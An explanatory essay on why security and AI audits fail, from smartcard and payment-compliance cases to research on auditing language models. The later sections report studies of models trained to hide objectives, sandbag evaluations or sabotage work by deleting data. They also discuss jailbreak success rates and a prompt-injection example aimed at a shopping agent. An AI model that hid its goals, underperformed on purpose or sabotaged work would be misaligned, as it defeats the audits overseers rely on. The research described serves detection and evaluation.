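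When a certified firm has a breach, the auditor may have assessed the firm incorrectly, the criteria may have left out the intruder's route, or the firm may have changed after the audit. The firm may also have been unlucky, since passing an audit doesn't reduce the risk to zero. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator needs the auditor's working papers and a record of the system on the day of the attack, and outsiders rarely get either.

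### Attacks that the laboratories did not think of

ROCA is a flaw in the way certain chips from the German manufacturer Infineon generated keys for RSA, a common method of encryption and digital signature. An RSA key starts with two large secret primes. The owner publishes their product, and the key is safe as long as nobody can work out the primes from it. Finding large primes takes a small chip a long time, so Infineon's software library tried only numbers of the form

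p = k × M + (65537<sup>a</sup> mod M)

where M is the product of the first few dozen primes or more, depending on the length of the key. Numbers of this form have no small factors, so the chip finds a prime sooner. But M is so large that few choices remain for k and a. In a common 2,048-bit key, each prime should contain about 1,000 bits of unpredictability, and these contained about 300.

There were still far too many possible primes to guess, but their regular form allowed researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic to calculate them by adapting a known mathematical technique. They published the attack in 2017. Breaking one 2,048-bit key took roughly a century of work on a single processor core, but an attacker could divide that work among rented machines for tens of thousands of dollars. Estonia had issued about 750,000 identity cards containing the affected chips, and people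 used these cards to sign contracts and vote online. In November 2017 the government suspended the cards' digital functions until holders updated their cards.

The flaw was inside the certified product. Infineon said at the time that the German certification authority had certified the function as part of a cryptographic library, and that nobody had found a mathematical weakness during certification. The evaluators evidently missed this attack, but the statement doesn't show whether they analysed the form of the primes or only checked that the function met its specification.

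*SoK*, independent researcher Punit Patel's 2026 review of how Common Criteria evaluations fail, reports that the evaluation was supposed to cover highly capable attackers. But the evaluation method has no specific task for finding an unknown flaw. A laboratory can search for known weaknesses and try attacks it thinks of. The marks may all have been correct, and the mistake was to treat them as covering attacks that nobody had invented. The 16 smartcard certificates that Janovsky and colleagues linked to ROCA are also closer to one failure than 16, because the flaw came from a shared library.

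A certified card terminal failed against a much simpler attack than ROCA, which required new mathematics, so this case is more embarrassing for the evaluators. Researchers cut a small hole in the terminal's case and hooked a paperclip onto an internal communication line. Many British cards at the time accepted the PIN from the terminal unencrypted, so someone listening on that line could record the PIN and enough data to copy the card's magnetic strip. Patel comments that nobody had considered such a cheap attack.

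Steven Murdoch, Mike Bond and Ross Anderson examined how the certification of card terminals failed, and they put much of the blame on vendors choosing and paying the laboratory. The paperclip attack shows that the search for attacks was too shallow, but it doesn't show that payment was the reason, since an independent laboratory might have missed it too.

### Nine ways an evaluation can go wrong

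Patel, who evaluated network and server products at an accredited American laboratory between 2019 and 2021, sorts the failures of Common Criteria evaluations into nine classes.

| Class | What goes wrong | When it usually comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The certified part includes components that nobody can document, or leaves out features that customers rely on | Early if too broad, often never if too narrow |
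| Profile | The product can't do what the vendor's chosen template requires | Early in the evaluation |
| Claims | The product behaves differently from the vendor's description | During testing |
| Evidence | Documents or test records don't support the verdict | During the evaluation |
| Cryptography | The vendor can't vouch for code and chips that it bought from others | During the evaluation |
| Test coverage | Testing is thin where it is difficult | Often never |
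| Vulnerability analysis | Customers mistake a limited search for a determined attack | Years later, after an attack |
| Instructions | Customers can't reach the certified settings, or don't know about them | Partly during the evaluation |
| Drift | The product or its settings change after certification | Often never |

Some of these failures mainly cause delays. In one of Patel's examples of a false claim, a vendor lists twelve encryption options, but the laboratory tries them one at a time and finds that the device offers nine. The vendor then corrects the description, so the audit has worked as it should. Customers ought to worry instead about failures that leave the certificate in place.

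Test coverage can be thin when a device or requirement is hard to test. If a device receives encrypted connections, the evaluator can start each connection from a laboratory computer and vary one setting at a time. If the device starts the connections itself, the evaluator depends on whatever controls the vendor built in, and Patel sometimes had to copy test software onto the device. For a few requirements, such as refusing to start after a failed self-test, the laboratory may need to test a specially modified version that no customer will run. Easy and difficult requirements get the same pass mark, so a metric that counts passes treats them as equally well tested.

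Even a careful test can leave weak evidence. When an evaluator enters a wrong password over an encrypted connection, the recording shows that the connection closed but not why. The device may have rejected the password or closed the connection because of an unrelated error. Anyone who checks the verdict later has to rely partly on the evaluator's notes.

Deployed systems can drift from what was certified, and preventing this drift can make them less secure. A Common Criteria certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration. When the vendor releases a security patch, a customer can install it and run an uncertified version, or keep the certified version with its known flaw. The certificate can be extended to the updated product, but that takes longer than releasing the patch. If an inspector scored organisations by the share of devices running a certified version, a hospital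 that patched promptly could score worse than one that never patched. Patel also describes settings that disappear when a device restarts, which leaves it outside the certified configuration without warning.

Patel doesn't estimate how common any of the nine failures is, and Patel's first-hand experience comes from one laboratory under one national scheme. Vulnerability analysis is also the part of the process furthest from Patel's own work. The list is therefore most useful for deciding what researchers should test. For example, they could send several laboratories a device that loses a required setting when it restarts, and count how many notice.

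### A compliant retailer loses 40 million card records

According to its chief executive, the American retail chain Target passed its audit under the payment card standard PCI DSS in September 2013. Between late November and mid-December, intruders copied the details of about 40 million payment cards.

A 2014 staff report for the US Senate's commerce committee traced the attack on Target. The intruders stole a login from a refrigeration contractor with access to one of Target's systems for suppliers. From there they reached the cash registers and installed software that copied card details from the registers' memory. Target's monitoring tools raised alerts, but the company's staff did not act on them in time.

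The criteria were part of the problem. PCI DSS required merchants to encrypt card numbers in storage and in transit over public networks, but not in a register's memory, where the intruders found them. It also encouraged, but did not require, merchants to separate card systems from the rest of the network. A retailer could therefore have met these rules and still lost the data in this way. The alerts illustrate a different problem. An auditor can confirm that monitoring tools are running without knowing whether anyone will respond to their alerts in December.

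Defenders of the standard can reply that Target must have stopped complying after September. A Visa executive said in 2009 that no company had yet been found to comply at the time of its breach. But investigators would probably find some lapse at most companies if they searched hard enough, so this record is not strong evidence for the standard. Suppose a standard has 200 requirements, and on any given day a firm meets each one with a probability of 99%, independently of the others. It then meets all 200 on only about 13% of days, so an investigator would find a lapse at about 87% of firms, whether or not they had been attacked.

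The reply also makes it impossible to show that the standard failed, because every breach is taken as proof that the firm had stopped complying. The standard's defenders could avoid this by stating in advance how long compliance should last, for instance that 80% of merchants that pass will still meet every requirement three months later. Inspectors could then test the prediction with surprise visits to a random sample of those merchants, most of which would never have had a breach.

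### The Delve allegations

Delve, an American start-up that sells software for getting through SOC 2 and other audits, faces an accusation that the conclusions of many audits were written before anyone had examined the evidence. This is a more basic accusation than in the Target case, where nobody disputes that an audit took place. It is unproven, and the company denies it.

*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), published online in March 2026 by an anonymous employee of a former client, describes a spreadsheet that was open to the public in December 2025 and linked to hundreds of clients' audit reports. The writer and people from other client firms analysed the files, which included 494 SOC 2 reports. Of these, 259 were type 2 reports, which cover a period of time.

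A sentence about security software on employees' devices appeared in 493 of the 494 reports. This is weak evidence of fraud, since clients of one company might well use its standard wording for similar controls. The test results are harder to explain this way. According to DeepDelver, the auditor said in all 259 type 2 reports that it could not test the same four controls, and gave the same reasons. One reason was that the client had made no significant changes to its staff's roles during the period. If each firm had a 90% chance of making no such change, the chance that all 259 made none would be less than one in 500 billion. Even at 99% per firm, it would be only about 7%.

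Another control required the client to have cyber insurance. All 259 reports stated that the auditor could not test it because no cyber incident had occurred, although an auditor can test it by looking at the insurance policy. The same word was missing from this explanation in every report. DeepDelver also claims that some drafts already contained the auditor's verdict while the spaces for the client's description, network diagram and signature were still empty.

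DeepDelver alleges that Delve supplied, as evidence, ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place and a standard list of ten risks, both of which clients could accept with a click. DeepDelver adds that the writer's own employer knew the policies it adopted were inaccurate but had no time to rewrite them.

If the allegations are true, the audit process failed at the first step, observation. Even a study showing that the controls prevent breaches would not make such a report meaningful. A study of agreement between auditors wouldn't have revealed the problem, because two auditors who sign the same template agree on every mark.

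In an email that DeepDelver reproduces, Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told clients that the claims were false and their reports valid. He said that human error had made the spreadsheet public and that it linked to drafts. According to AIChief, Delve says that independent licensed auditors issue the final reports. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) quotes a video of 3 April in which the founders call the posts "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower". Kaushik also said that the posts relied on fabricated claims and data taken out of context. Delve then offered all customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, according to Infinity Compliance (2026).

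An auditor could reasonably start from a draft report with the expected results filled in and correct it after testing. DeepDelver alleges that audit firms signed the drafts unchanged. Comparing the drafts with the signed reports and with dated records of each test would settle this. The host of *Delve into compliance theatre*, an episode of the podcast Complex Systems, has worked as a compliance officer for American health-privacy law and finds the claims credible. Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. Neither the host's opinion nor the removal shows what the auditors did.

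In March 2026, attackers stole the credentials for publishing LiteLLM, a widely used software library, and released two versions containing malicious code, which were available for about 40 minutes. The recruiting company Mercor was among the victims. LiteLLM's maker had obtained its SOC 2 report and ISO 27001 certificate through Delve. ComplianceHub.wiki (2026) describes a resulting class action in a federal court in Texas, amended on 5 April, that names Mercor, Delve and LiteLLM's maker as defendants. No court had found any of them liable when that account appeared, and no ruling or criminal charge against Delve seems to have been reported since.

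The complaint refers to at least 494 fabricated reports, but that number matches DeepDelver's count of the leaked SOC 2 reports, so it is probably not independent evidence. ComplianceHub.wiki adds that LiteLLM's maker left Delve after the breach and said it would seek new certification through a competitor, which the complaint treats as an implicit admission. It could equally be an ordinary response to such publicity. The breach doesn't show that the audit was false, because properly audited firms also lose credentials. Even if it was false, the plaintiffs would still need to show that a genuine audit would probably have prevented the theft.

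### What the accountants' institute has changed

In October 2026 the AICPA opened its draft revision of the SOC 2 criteria for public comment until 15 January 2027. According to Umesh, the draft would merge criteria, remove unnecessary ones, cover attacks on AI models, and add points on disclosing AI-generated outputs and managing training data. Firms could adopt the new criteria early.

None of the reported changes concerns who writes an auditor's conclusions or when, so the revision does not seem to address the weakness alleged at Delve. SOC 2 criteria describe what a provider's controls should achieve, while the auditor's duties come from the profession's attestation standards and code of conduct. The AICPA is revising the attestation standards separately, citing sustainability reporting and other new kinds of assurance as reasons in its announcement, AICPA (2026).

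A change to peer review, in which accountants inspect the work of other accounting firms, addresses the problem much more directly. *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026) describes an alert sent to reviewers in May. The alert warns that some firms' SOC 2 audits have identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests, and that such audits do not meet professional standards. The article does not name Delve, and the journal had already warned about "fast and easy" SOC reports in February, before DeepDelver's post.

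According to the alert, reviewers often cannot detect the problem from a single audit file. If they see warning signs, such as an unreasonably short timetable, they may select and compare several audits, often about five, from different partners in the firm. A customer would struggle to do the same because it normally sees only its own supplier's report.

Comparing five of a firm's reports, chosen at random, would usually expose widespread copying. If half of the firm's reports came from one template, the five would include at least two of them about 81% of the time. If only a tenth did, the chance would be about 8%. According to the Journal of Accountancy, a firm with nonconforming audits may have to change its quality procedures or let an outside party review its completed work. A firm could get past a text comparison by having software reword each report, so reviewers would still need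 evidence that someone had carried out the tests.

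## AI audits tested on models with known properties

Some AI developers now audit their models for hidden tendencies before release. Researchers test these audits by planting a fault in a model and checking whether the auditor finds it, much as others tested website scanners. Because they planted the fault, they know what the auditor should find, whereas a peer reviewer of SOC 2 files can't be sure. They usually plant a behaviour or an aim by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on chosen examples. They call the result a model organism, after the animals that biologists study in place of people.

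### One hidden objective and four teams

In an influential early experiment in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit systematic biases in reward models, the programs developers often use to score a chat model's answers during training. They also trained it to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams of people then investigated the model, and three found the hidden objective.

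The experiment showed that people can find a planted objective, but it gave little evidence of how reliably they can do so. All four teams examined the same model, which may have been unusually easy or hard to audit. They weren't given a model without a planted objective, so nobody learned how often they would have reported one that wasn't there. The teams also can't repeat the exercise now that they know the answer.

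AI agents can repeat an audit as often as a researcher likes. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations at once and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Later that year, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a copy of the hidden-objective model so that other researchers could try their own methods on it (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

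### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

In February 2026, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger collection of models, made by planting 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a freely available model. The behaviours include agreeing with users who are wrong, inventing references on AI safety, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it. They also used two kinds of training to stop the models from admitting the behaviour, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

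The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could chat with the target and sometimes had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it had to submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and an AI judge counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 audits per tool.

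| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with the helper | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of the model's answer, with the helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
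| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper improved the audits because the agent used the tools badly on its own. The agent never used the raw-text tool in two thirds of the audits where it was available. The honesty tool made audits worse because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. A tool that brings out useful evidence may therefore still make an audit worse. A stronger agent might use the same tools better.

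Success also varied widely between targets, which the averages don't show. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group of models and 22.2% of audits of the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. With chat alone, the agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but the habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. The 896 audits cover 14 behaviours, so a different 14 could easily have given a different average.

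Allowing ten guesses is also generous. An auditor who knew the list of 14 behaviours and named ten at random would succeed 71% of the time without looking at the model. The agent did not have the list, so its results reflect investigation. But the rules gave it no way to report that a model had none of the behaviours, and a client would have to work out which of the ten guesses, if any, was right.

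### Checking that the behaviour is there

A miss counts against the auditor only if the model really has the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this with 50 scenarios per model and found that all 56 models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did, though some could still have shown it only rarely.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, set a stricter test in advance for 13 smaller AuditBench models, built on Qwen3-14B. (This is a different Kane from the validity theorist.) To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts designed to trigger it, and more often than the original Qwen model by a margin clearly above 20 percentage points. Seven of the 13 passed. The six that failed included the pro-Russian model and the one that flatters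 users.

If those six never showed their behaviour, a perfect auditor could find only seven of 13, or 54%. The true ceiling is probably higher, because a model can fail the test and still misbehave sometimes. The result doesn't apply directly to the Llama models behind the main AuditBench figures, but it does mean that a benchmark of planted faults should state how often each fault appears, so that readers can tell whether the auditor missed a fault or the model rarely showed it.

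### What clean models add

A hit rate alone can't tell a developer how worried to be when an auditor flags a model. That also depends on how often the auditor flags clean models:

P(hidden objective, given a flag) = p × h ÷ [p × h + (1 − p) × f]

Suppose that 5% of models have a hidden objective and the auditor finds it 58% of the time, the best rate in AuditBench. If the auditor also flags 20% of clean models, a flagged model has only a 13% chance of having a hidden objective. If it flags 1% of clean models, the chance is 75%. AuditBench's main results include no clean models, so they give a hit rate but not a false-alarm rate.

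*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners on sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during an evaluation. One team prepared five models, of which two did worse than they could under certain conditions and three were benign. The team had to prove that each sandbagger could score at least ten points higher on some test, so that the hidden ability was known. It could also give any of the models harmless oddities, such as switching languages, to see whether these would mislead the auditors.

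A second team then spent up to 160 person-hours examining the models and classified one of the five correctly, identifying one sandbagger but missing the other and wrongly flagging all three benign models. According to the Alignment Forum post *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, the auditors were more than 90% confident that each of the three benign models was a sandbagger. They gave the sandbagger they missed a 25% chance of sandbagging and called it "the only model that should be deployed."

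Five models are too few to show that the auditors did worse than guessing, since coin tosses would get at most one right about 19% of the time. Chance is less likely to explain the auditors' overconfidence. If three independent judgements each have a 90% chance of being right, all three will be wrong about once in a thousand times. These three were probably not independent, though, because the same kind of oddity may have misled the auditors each time.

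In a second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer brought out the full ability of every sandbagging model. But it sometimes improved the benign models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training for removing sandbagging, which is easier than detecting it.

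Anthropic got a much better result in January 2026, on an easier task. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested an audit on five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They trained three to sabotage work at the company, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide it. The other two were benign. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to study the results. He identified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

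The agent's own summary and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had noticed incriminating conversations with the other two, but these barely affected the averages. For example, if a saboteur scores 10 for outrageous behavior in 20 of 2,000 conversations and averages 2 in the rest, its overall average is only 2.08. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. A customer who saw only the averages would have missed it.

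The choice of benign models affects the result as much as the choice of saboteurs. Anthropic's benign models misbehaved more than its released Claude models, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. Treutlein and colleagues write that even the average scores would have exposed all three saboteurs if the benign models had behaved as well as released ones. Taylor's group made its benign models look suspicious on purpose. A false-alarm rate from either experiment therefore applies only to benign models like the ones it used.

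| Experiment | Auditor | Planted property found | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Four human teams, one model | By 3 of 4 teams | None included |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agent with its best tool, 56 models | In 58% of audits | None in the main results |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | One human team, five models | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | One researcher with an AI agent, five models | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

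Even a mediocre auditor could get the perfect score in the last row. Finding all three faulty models is consistent with a true hit rate as low as 37%, and flagging neither of the two clean models is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 78% (one-sided 95% limits). An auditor would have to clear 59 clean models in a row to show that its false-alarm rate is below 5%. Sheshadri and colleagues made nearly that many faulty models, so an experiment of this size is feasible, at least with AI auditors that don't need two hours of a senior researcher's time for every five models.

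### Planted and natural behaviours

Developers mainly want to find flaws that nobody planted, which come from ordinary training on a vast range of material. Fine-tuning a model to plant a flaw concentrates on one behaviour and may leave traces that make that behaviour easier to find.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether the method used to train a quirk into a model affects how easily the quirk can be identified. They gave small models, with about a billion parameters, one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted the training so that the resulting models showed it about equally often. Then they tried to identify the quirks with four tools that read a model's internal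 activity.

The tools' success varied greatly between versions with the same quirk. Quirks were often harder to read when the researchers had worked them into the model's original training, which of the seven methods most resembles how a flaw would arise naturally. Results on quickly fine-tuned models may therefore make these tools look better than they are. No other ranking of the methods held across all the quirks, tools and types of model, so researchers can't use the experiment to correct other results.

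Planting a property in a model can also damage the model in ways that affect the audit. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 published models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as one for when to buy a car. The models' general chat quality had fallen to 86% of the original model's, and a score for how natural their reasoning looked had fallen to 47%. An auditor might do badly on such a model because the model can no longer explain its behavior, or might notice that something is wrong without finding out what.

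Wang and colleagues had an AI agent audit 163 models with a planted medical bias, such as recommending low doses for Asian patients. The agent found racial biases most easily and age biases least easily. Among models with the racial bias, a tool that reads internal activity revealed more about the bias in those that had kept more of their medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49). Among models with a gender bias, the tool revealed less in those that chatted better (−0.40). These are only correlations, but they suggest that damage to a model's abilities can make a planted bias either easier or harder to find.

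Taylor and colleagues also expect errors in both directions. Their sandbaggers learned to underperform without reasoning about it, so they left no written plan for an auditor to read. A model that arrived at sandbagging by its own reasoning might be easier to catch because it might leave such a plan, or harder to catch if it actively resisted the auditors. In Anthropic's test, some of the incriminating statements may have been a by-product of how the researchers trained the saboteurs. A saboteur that arose naturally might also behave well whenever it recognised a test.

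Kane and colleagues carried out one of the few tests on natural behaviours. They trained a model on examples of a suspected behaviour while letting only a small share of the usual parameters change. A model that already has the tendency should pick it up more readily than one that doesn't. The model they tested, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sometimes falsely claims to have run code. With 5% of the parameters free to change, it showed this behaviour at 64% of the level it reached with all of them free. For two control behaviours, lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, the figure was 0%.

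The method also distinguished all seven AuditBench models that had passed the stricter check from the original Qwen model. But the auditor has to suspect the right behaviour beforehand, and Kane and colleagues did not establish how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm. In the natural test, the researchers treated the two control behaviours as absent because an earlier search had found no prompt that triggered them, but that search could have missed one. With a planted behaviour, the experimenter at least knows what the training was meant to add.

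Researchers could combine the strengths of both kinds of test by keeping old models whose flaws came to light after release. They could mix these with models that have planted flaws of similar severity, then give the whole set to auditors who had not heard of the natural flaws. If auditors found 60% of the planted flaws and 20% of the natural ones, readers of other planted-flaw results would know roughly how much to discount them. Such auditors might be difficult to find among humans, and an AI auditor's training data might describe the flaws.

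### When the audit's own code is wrong

Most of these experiments use software to question a model and score its answers, and a mistake in that software can produce a convincing but false result. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, documented such mistakes in their own work. They audited benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to compare models, by altering the questions and measuring how the scores changed. Rewording a question should make little difference to a model's answer, but reversing its meaning should usually change it.

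They found five kinds of fault:

- The altered question never reached the model.
- A program that searched for answers in the model's text misread or missed them.
- The scoring did not follow the benchmark's own rules.
- The calculation of error margins ignored the fact that each altered question had an original to pair it with.
- The audit used one measure for all benchmarks, although some are designed so that a fair model's answers should *not* change.

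The first fault arose when the researchers changed how questions labelled their answer options. The scoring program rewrote each question in its own fixed format, which removed the change. As a result, every supposedly altered question on two benchmarks, TruthfulQA and BBQ, was identical to the original. A model would give the same answers to both versions, and a reader would conclude that the benchmark was robust to a change the audit had not tested.

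The scoring fault reversed the meaning of a result on CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark for social bias made up of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotyped than the other. The program counted the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer. Mistral-7B's score of 0.99 therefore looked like excellent fairness but meant that the model had chosen the stereotyped sentence almost every time.

Li and colleagues also introduced a new fault while repairing the first one. On a fourth benchmark, ToxiGen, the new fault made rewording appear to have exactly no effect. They noticed only because they inspected the program's raw output, since the final figures would not have shown the fault.

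After the repairs, Li and colleagues applied six checks to five safety benchmarks and two models. None of the ten combinations met the standard for a confirmed conclusion. Three were unsuitable for the method, three used scoring that nobody had validated, two failed a numerical check, and two passed every check in operation. No combination could have been confirmed, whatever the data, because two of the six checks were still only proposals. They state this and draw no conclusion about whether the benchmarks are valid.

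The faults are more informative than the zero because several produced numbers that looked publishable, and a customer or regulator who saw only the final report could not have detected the faults. They all come from one team's code, tested on two small models with 200 questions per benchmark, so they don't show how common such faults are elsewhere.

Teams could look for faults in a test by running it on simple programs with known properties. On CrowS-Pairs, for example, a program that always picks the stereotyped sentence should score as heavily biased, and one that picks at random should score as fair. If the first program scores as less biased than the second, the team has found a fault in the test before using it on a real model.

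## Building metrics of AI properties from audit results

A test with no bugs in its code can still measure the wrong thing. AI developers publish scores for "safety", "robustness" and "reasoning", and customers and regulators often read them as they would a security certificate. A metric built from such scores needs the same chain of evidence as the payroll firm's 92%. It also has to remain valid for systems that change every few weeks and may behave differently during a test.

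### What AI evaluations report

Most published scores come from benchmarks. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks presented at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". About 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured the intended property, and 16% used error margins or statistical tests to compare results.

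Error margins matter because many benchmarks are small. Suppose one model answers 82% of 200 questions correctly and another answers 79%. A leaderboard would rank the first model higher, but if the two sets of answers are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 5 points in the second model's favour to 11 points in the first's.

A larger benchmark doesn't help if its tasks are unrepresentative. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how well the model handles awkward numbers.

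The review's percentages are rough. Two reviewers assessed each of 46 papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.52. The review also accepted weak evidence of validity, such as authors suggesting that their design better reflected what users want, so the share of benchmarks with strong evidence is probably well below 53%.

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on leading AI models, written by developers and outside bodies between 2023 and early 2025. Each report received a score from 0 to 2 for how fully it disclosed each of nine kinds of information. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Only three reports included any information on selection and pay, and these mostly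 described people hired to provide a human score for comparison. No report stated which changes to the system would make its findings out of date.

These scores measure disclosure, not quality. A report that said nobody had reviewed it, and explained why, would get full marks for that item. But the pollution audits in Gujarat show how much a reader loses by not knowing who chose and paid the auditor. Rules seldom call for this information. Of 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined, eight called for disclosure about the integrity of the process and two for disclosure about the auditor's access.

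Even a law that requires publication may produce little data. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain software to screen applicants to have it audited for bias every year and to publish a summary that includes impact ratios. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that student investigators had checked 391 employers and found 18 audit summaries. The law covers only software that plays a large part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does, so outsiders can't tell whether the other 373 broke the law or were exempt.

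In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The reviewers disagreed widely about whether companies had published what the law requires, which is a much simpler question than whether their software is fair. The published ratios may also look better than typical ones, because an employer with poor ratios has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it.

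### Starting from the claim

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, recommend stating the claim first and then working out what evidence it needs. They distinguish a criterion, which an evaluator can measure directly, from a construct. One of their examples is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score can support several claims, each harder to justify than the one before:

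- The model will answer other questions of this kind correctly. The evaluator has to show that the questions cover the three subjects and that the result carries over to other settings.
- The model would pass a doctoral qualifying exam. This also requires evidence that GPQA scores predict exam results.
- The model is good at reasoning. Reasoning is a construct, so the evaluator also needs evidence that GPQA scores rise with other measures of reasoning and don't just reflect memorised facts.

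An imperfect test can therefore be useful if the claim is narrow enough. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) condenses the approach into three questions for policymakers: what is the claim, what did the developer test, and do the two match? The broadest claims are the hardest to validate because they depend on a nomological network of the kind Cronbach and Meehl described, and Salaudeen and colleagues point out that AI research has no explicit one.

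Without such a network, a score can easily reflect something else. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) took a method that psychologists use to find the abilities behind test scores and applied it to results from a public leaderboard. The main "ability" it found appeared to be the model's size. Larger models do better at almost everything, so scores rise together even on tasks that have little else in common. Kearns's own method treats size separately, and it predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an existing method based on scaling laws. A metric of resistance to attack should be checked in a similar way. If it no longer predicts anything among models of the same size, it gives a customer no more information than the size does.

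Evaluators can also disagree because they mean different things by the same word. In *Position* (2025), Hanna Wallach and colleagues separate four levels of measurement: the broad idea, a precise definition of it, the measuring tool and the resulting numbers. AI researchers often skip the precise definition. Suppose a web page contains an instruction for a shopping agent to recommend a certain kettle. The agent tells its user about the instruction, compares ten kettles and recommends that one because it is the cheapest. Two teams might disagree about whether this was a successful attack, and more testing won't settle it until they agree on a definition.

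### When two success rates are comparable

Security testers often summarise their results as an attack success rate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many comparisons of these rates are meaningless. In one published study, a new way of getting a model to comply with harmful requests succeeded 89% of the time and an older one 31%. But the new method produced 392 answers to each request and in effect counted a success if any of them complied, while the older one produced a single answer. A request that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

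Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone achieves by sending plain harmful requests, with no attack method, to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, on a setting that makes its answers more random. Of these requests, 83% succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 elaborate attack methods reached 88% on the same model with about as many tries, although a different program judged the answers. That study reported 31% for plain requests, but it tried each only once.

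The test requests may also be the wrong ones. The earlier study included ten requests that supposedly broke providers' rules on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues found that complying with one of them would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A model that answered the two harmless requests would look less safe.

The judge, usually another AI model, makes mistakes too. On average,

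measured rate = true rate × share of successes the judge catches + (1 − true rate) × share of failures it wrongly counts as successes

Suppose attacks succeed half the time on two systems. On the first, the judge correctly identifies 90% of the successes but also counts 30% of the failures as successes, which gives a measured success rate of 60%. On the second, it identifies 76% of the successes and miscounts 16% of the failures, which gives a measured rate of 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both systems, so its overall accuracy would not reveal that its errors make two equally vulnerable systems look different. Chouldechova and colleagues want evaluators to report the judge's errors separately for each system.

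### Levels of assurance and an insurer's certificate

Success rates describe one system under one kind of attack, but regulators often want to know about the whole company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of leading AI developers.

| Level | Auditor's access | Length and estimated cost | What the audit could still miss |
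|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | The system through its programming interface, and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Undisclosed systems, habits that differ from the documents, any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Several systems, many internal records, staff interviews | Months; $1 million or more | Problems outside the areas sampled, sophisticated fraud |
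| 3, high | Everything, including the inner workings of all models | Years; several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
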